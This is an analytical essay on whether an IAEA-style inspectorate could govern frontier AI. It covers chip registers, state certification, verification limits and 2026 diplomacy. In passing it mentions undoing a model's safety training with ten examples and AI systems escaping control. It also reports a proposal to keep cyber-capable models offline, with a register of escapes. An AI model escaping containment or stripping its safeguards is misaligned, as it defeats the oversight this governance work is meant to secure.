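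Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that an inspectorate would need access and credibility. Access would let inspectors know where the largest data centres are, check that no chips have gone missing and that nobody has taken a model's weights out on a thumb drive, and audit the models themselves. Credibility would require nearly all governments to believe that the inspectors know their subject and care only about the facts. Brundage thinks this calls for rigorous procedures and a very international staff.

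The two requirements can conflict. Many of the people who understand frontier models best are American or Chinese, and many have worked for the developers. A staff drawn from a hundred countries would look more neutral but might know less, at least at first. A developer would also hesitate to show its methods to an expert from a rival country, and the developer's government might reject that inspector, as Iran rejected some IAEA inspectors.

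Brundage expects access to be much harder at smaller sites. Tracking the ten largest data centres may be quite feasible, but tracking the top 100 would be much harder and the top 1,000 harder still. Inspectors might also struggle to learn whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

Speed is another problem. Nuclear experts use the term "breakout time" for how long a state would need to make a weapon once it had decided to. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep this at around a year, which left time to negotiate. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or even seconds, though he adds that nobody knows. If he is right, annual visits would achieve little, and the inspectorate would need continuous monitoring, which auditors cannot yet provide.

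### Inspecting companies or certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different body, which would certify states whose own regulators hold AI developers to minimum international standards. The closest existing examples are the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses national controls on money laundering.

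Certified states would enforce the scheme through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making such bans a condition of certification, so that a government that kept trading with an uncertified country would put its own certificate at risk. Countries could then avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together, whereas with ordinary sanctions each country would prefer that the others bear the cost.

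The import ban would be hard to apply, however, because a customs officer can see that a crate contains car parts but not which AI model helped to design them. The ban on chip sales looks more practical.

Certifying states is closer to how safeguards work. The IAEA makes its agreements with governments, receives its reports from national authorities, and draws its conclusions about states. If a Japanese power company hid plutonium, Japan would be in breach. Under state certification, a developer would answer to its national regulator, and that country's government would answer to the international body. This also fits how treaties work, since they bind governments, which then bind companies. To inspect OpenAI, an international agency would need legal authority inside the United States, which only the United States could grant.

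Trager and colleagues describe their plan as different from the IAEA, because national regulators would deal with the companies and foreigners would see fewer secrets. They are right, because IAEA inspectors also enter plants and take their own measurements. Certification based on a regulator's files would copy the legal structure of safeguards without the independent evidence. The plan does allow an international body to monitor companies directly, as a service for states that want it, but the states with frontier developers are probably the least likely to ask for it.

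Spot checks could supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose a national regulator inspects its developers 40 times a year, and the international body repeats ten of those inspections, chosen at random. If the regulator had covered up problems in four of the 40, the chance that at least one of the four would be among the ten is:

1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 70%

The body would still have to recognise a cover-up, but it would need to do only a quarter of the regulator's work to make cheating risky, and foreign inspectors would see much less of each company. Belfield regards the two designs as ends of a spectrum, and a certifier with the right to make spot checks would fall between them.

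### The case against the nuclear comparison

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue broadly against comparing AI with nuclear technology. They note that AI is useful in almost every industry, while nuclear technology supplies less than 10% of the world's energy and matters to governments mainly because of weapons. Suppliers can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium, but Horowitz and Kahn see no AI input that anyone can control in the same way. They also argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even a crude one changes its position in the world. The value of AI rises gradually as it improves, so there is no obvious point at which inspectors should raise the alarm.

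In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Stewart (2023) objects that nobody has yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. He takes the nuclear experience to show that states act together only once they agree on the danger. According to a summary in Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, he also argues that private companies dominate AI and that it is intangible, and so harder to safeguard than nuclear material. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, also conclude that the two technologies are too different for the same model to work.

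Few supporters of an inspectorate want to put all of AI under inspection, and AI's general use is a good reason not to. Belfield would cover only the most advanced AI chips, which he estimates make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips. IAEA safeguards are also selective, and do not cover the cobalt that hospitals use to treat cancer.

Private companies run many of the plants that IAEA inspectors visit, so private ownership does not rule out inspection, but it does create a lobby against it. Belfield notes that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry opposed a verification agreement for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. AI developers have similar secrets to protect and a great deal of money to spend on lobbying.

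Belfield accepts that a finished AI model is intangible but argues that the process that produces it is not. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, so inspectors could hardly miss the site.

His reply covers making a model but not copying one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. An inspectorate would have to do most of its work before a developer released a model's weights, because anyone could copy and change them afterwards.

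The most serious objection is that there is no agreed threshold for when AI becomes too dangerous. Belfield answers that the leading governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will show how serious the threat is. But a test can only show what a model can do, and governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Brundage suggests starting with outcomes that almost everyone wants to avoid, such as AI that escapes human control or makes biological weapons easy to build. He concedes that such standards might cover only the most extreme risks.

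Horowitz and Kahn prefer other models, including the International Civil Aviation Organization. Trager and colleagues also build on that organisation, so the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Horowitz and Kahn give good reasons to doubt that a few countries could keep AI from the rest, but those reasons are much weaker objections to a body that lets every country have AI and checks whether each government enforces common safety rules.

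### Could chips take the place of uranium?

Horowitz and Kahn accept that chips are the nearest thing AI has to uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Brundage thinks this makes chips easier to monitor than nuclear material, because there is only one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. Belfield's comparison is fairer because it sets suppliers against suppliers, whereas Brundage's sets them against countries that have nuclear weapons. Belfield found that each type of equipment controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

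Belfield would begin with a register that tracks each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre. At a minimum, it would need reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later, inspectors could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded signal and timing the response. A response that took a few microseconds too long would suggest that someone had moved the chip. Hoarding chips would not help a state for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive.

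Horowitz and Kahn reply that the concentration is temporary, since Chinese companies have a strong incentive to catch up, and that smugglers already get around the controls. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and that the US Department of Justice has since broken up. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 5,300 chips, slightly more than the imaginary developer in the earlier example secretly diverted.

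Better algorithms weaken the controls further. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, which could not freely buy the best American chips, released a model that it claimed rivalled the leading ones at a fraction of the cost.

Controlling uranium allows suppliers to withhold it and inspectors to count it. Chips seem much better suited to counting than to withholding. A register of chips would still help inspectors find large data centres even if export controls only delayed a determined country by a few years.

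### The missing bargain

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology and an undertaking by the five weapon states to negotiate on disarmament. The IAEA still runs a technical cooperation programme that gives members equipment, material and training while they meet their safeguards obligations. Krawec suggests studying whether AI could have an equivalent.

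Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT. Its members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that complied with the new agency's rules. Trager and colleagues propose offering access to markets, shared monitoring staff and help with safe AI technology.

Many countries would find such offers attractive. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing) and China about 15%, leaving roughly 10% for everyone else. But countries with few chips have little to inspect. The offer suits countries that want to buy many chips and lack strong rules. Belfield gives the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as examples, though he expects them to resent the condition.

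Open models make the offer less valuable, because a government that can download a capable model for free has less reason to admit inspectors in return for the chips to train its own.

The offer hardly works for the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. The United States largely controls the technology that would be the reward. China has been under American chip restrictions since October 2022 and is building its own industry. Belfield thinks an agency made up of the United States and its allies is more likely than one that includes China, partly because of Chinese anger over the chip restrictions and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could set useful standards for its members, but it could not tell them what Chinese developers were doing, which is probably what they would most want to know. The IAEA, by contrast, included the Soviet Union from the start.

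The United States and China resemble the NPT's weapon states more than the states that accepted full inspection in three respects. They already have the most advanced technology, they see it as a source of national power, and each can veto action against itself in the Security Council. Unlike nuclear weapons, frontier models have mostly commercial uses. But if an AI inspectorate copied the IAEA's rules exactly, its inspectors would have wide rights in countries with few frontier models. In the two countries with the most, they might see only the sites that each government chose to offer.

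Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a better guide to what might persuade them. Each side accepted limits and checks because the other did. Brundage describes a similar benefit for AI, where shared minimum standards would let competitors take basic precautions without fearing that everyone else was skipping them.

A simple model shows when this would work. Suppose (all the values are invented) that a country gains 3 if both countries keep to agreed precautions, and 1 if both abandon them. A country that cheats while the other complies gains 4. Inspectors catch cheating with probability p, and the other country then abandons its precautions too, so the cheat gains only 1. On average, cheating is worth:

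4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p

This is less than 3 if p is greater than one-third, so even fairly weak inspections would be enough. But suppose a government believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate all the others, and values successful cheating at 100. Inspectors would then have to catch cheating about 98% of the time, and early enough for the other country to respond. Agreement may therefore depend less on the inspectors' skill than on how much each government thinks it could win by cheating.

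### Which IAEA tools could carry over

Krawec avoids the question of whether to create an "IAEA for AI". She lists 24 tools that the agency uses to evaluate states and looks for an AI version of each, both for developing models and for computing power. She considers how complex each tool would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would want to use it, and how soon it could start. She examines three of them closely:

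| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database of published material | A public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, through which states report more than they must, such as exports of uranium ore concentrate | Extra reports by developers on incidents, computing and outside audits | Medium | Developers would have to agree |
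| Physical Inventory Listing, an itemised list of the nuclear material in a facility | A confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low | Somebody would need the power to demand it |

The ratings are her own judgement of how easy each tool would be to introduce, not of how much it would reveal. The tool with the lowest rating would probably be the hardest to evade. A developer could keep a training run out of the news and its voluntary reports, but inspectors with a hardware list could still count the chips.

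The IAEA can check published information against what states must declare. For an AI database, the only declarations to check against would be voluntary ones, such as system cards. Even so, if shipping records showed far more chips going to a site than a company's announcements could explain, a journalist or regulator could ask why.

Krawec rates the hardware list as low because no international body exists to require it. A national government could require one from data centres on its territory much sooner. If several governments used the same format, an international agency could later check the lists.

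### Thirteen years to an inspection agreement

The IAEA was set up quickly. Eighty-one countries approved its Statute in October 1956 and it began work in July 1957, according to RSIS (2023), a Singapore school of international studies. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Broader safeguards took longer, mostly because states had to be persuaded to let inspectors in. Belfield counts 13 years from the agency's founding to INFCIRC/153, and the Additional Protocol came 40 years after it was founded.

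AI has moved so fast that a treaty negotiated over ten years might regulate a kind of system that nobody builds any more. When Belfield wrote his paper in September 2024, he expected GPT-5 to be among the first models that government institutes would test in earnest. Two years later, OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra. He also thought the largest training run could grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4 and 2030.

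Among supporters, RSIS argues that governments can learn from the nuclear experience and avoid repeating its decades of false starts. Trager and colleagues propose starting with a global summit, aiming to agree on the body's structure within six months, and leaving the detailed standards for later. They would also let a small group of countries begin without the rest. This could produce an organisation in a year or two, but the United States and China might not admit it to their data centres. Belfield, another supporter, accepts that building these institutions may take years or decades.

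### Where governments stood in late 2026

The first meeting of all United Nations members specifically on AI governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission went further, calling for mandatory testing before release, with outside experts given enough access to judge the risks. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI passed agreed thresholds. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). That week, Britain's prime minister, Andy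 Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement when his country chaired the G20.

Scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, made a narrower proposal on 13 October. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports 463 signatories from 34 countries. They want developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks off the internet by default. An international body would write standards for safer ways of connecting them and keep a register of escapes, which it would eventually publish.

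This proposal partly avoids the problem that no agreed line marks when a capability becomes too dangerous. Inspectors can check whether a computer has a network connection, and investigators can confirm that an escape happened, even though people may disagree for years about which capabilities are too dangerous. But if the register relied on developers to report their own failures, the most careful developers would again appear to have the worst records.

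Other experts and officials doubt that a new body is necessary. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. That view is compatible with the scientists' proposal, since containment standards are meant to prevent engineering failures. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). But relying on the Act would help Europeans more than anyone else, because the Commission's powers largely end at the EU's borders.

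After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

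On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing models before release and on keeping humans in control. The two countries' leaders were due to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent did not mention inspections in the remarks reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

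An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but each side would learn only what the other chose to tell it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but did not begin inspecting each other's missile sites until 1988.
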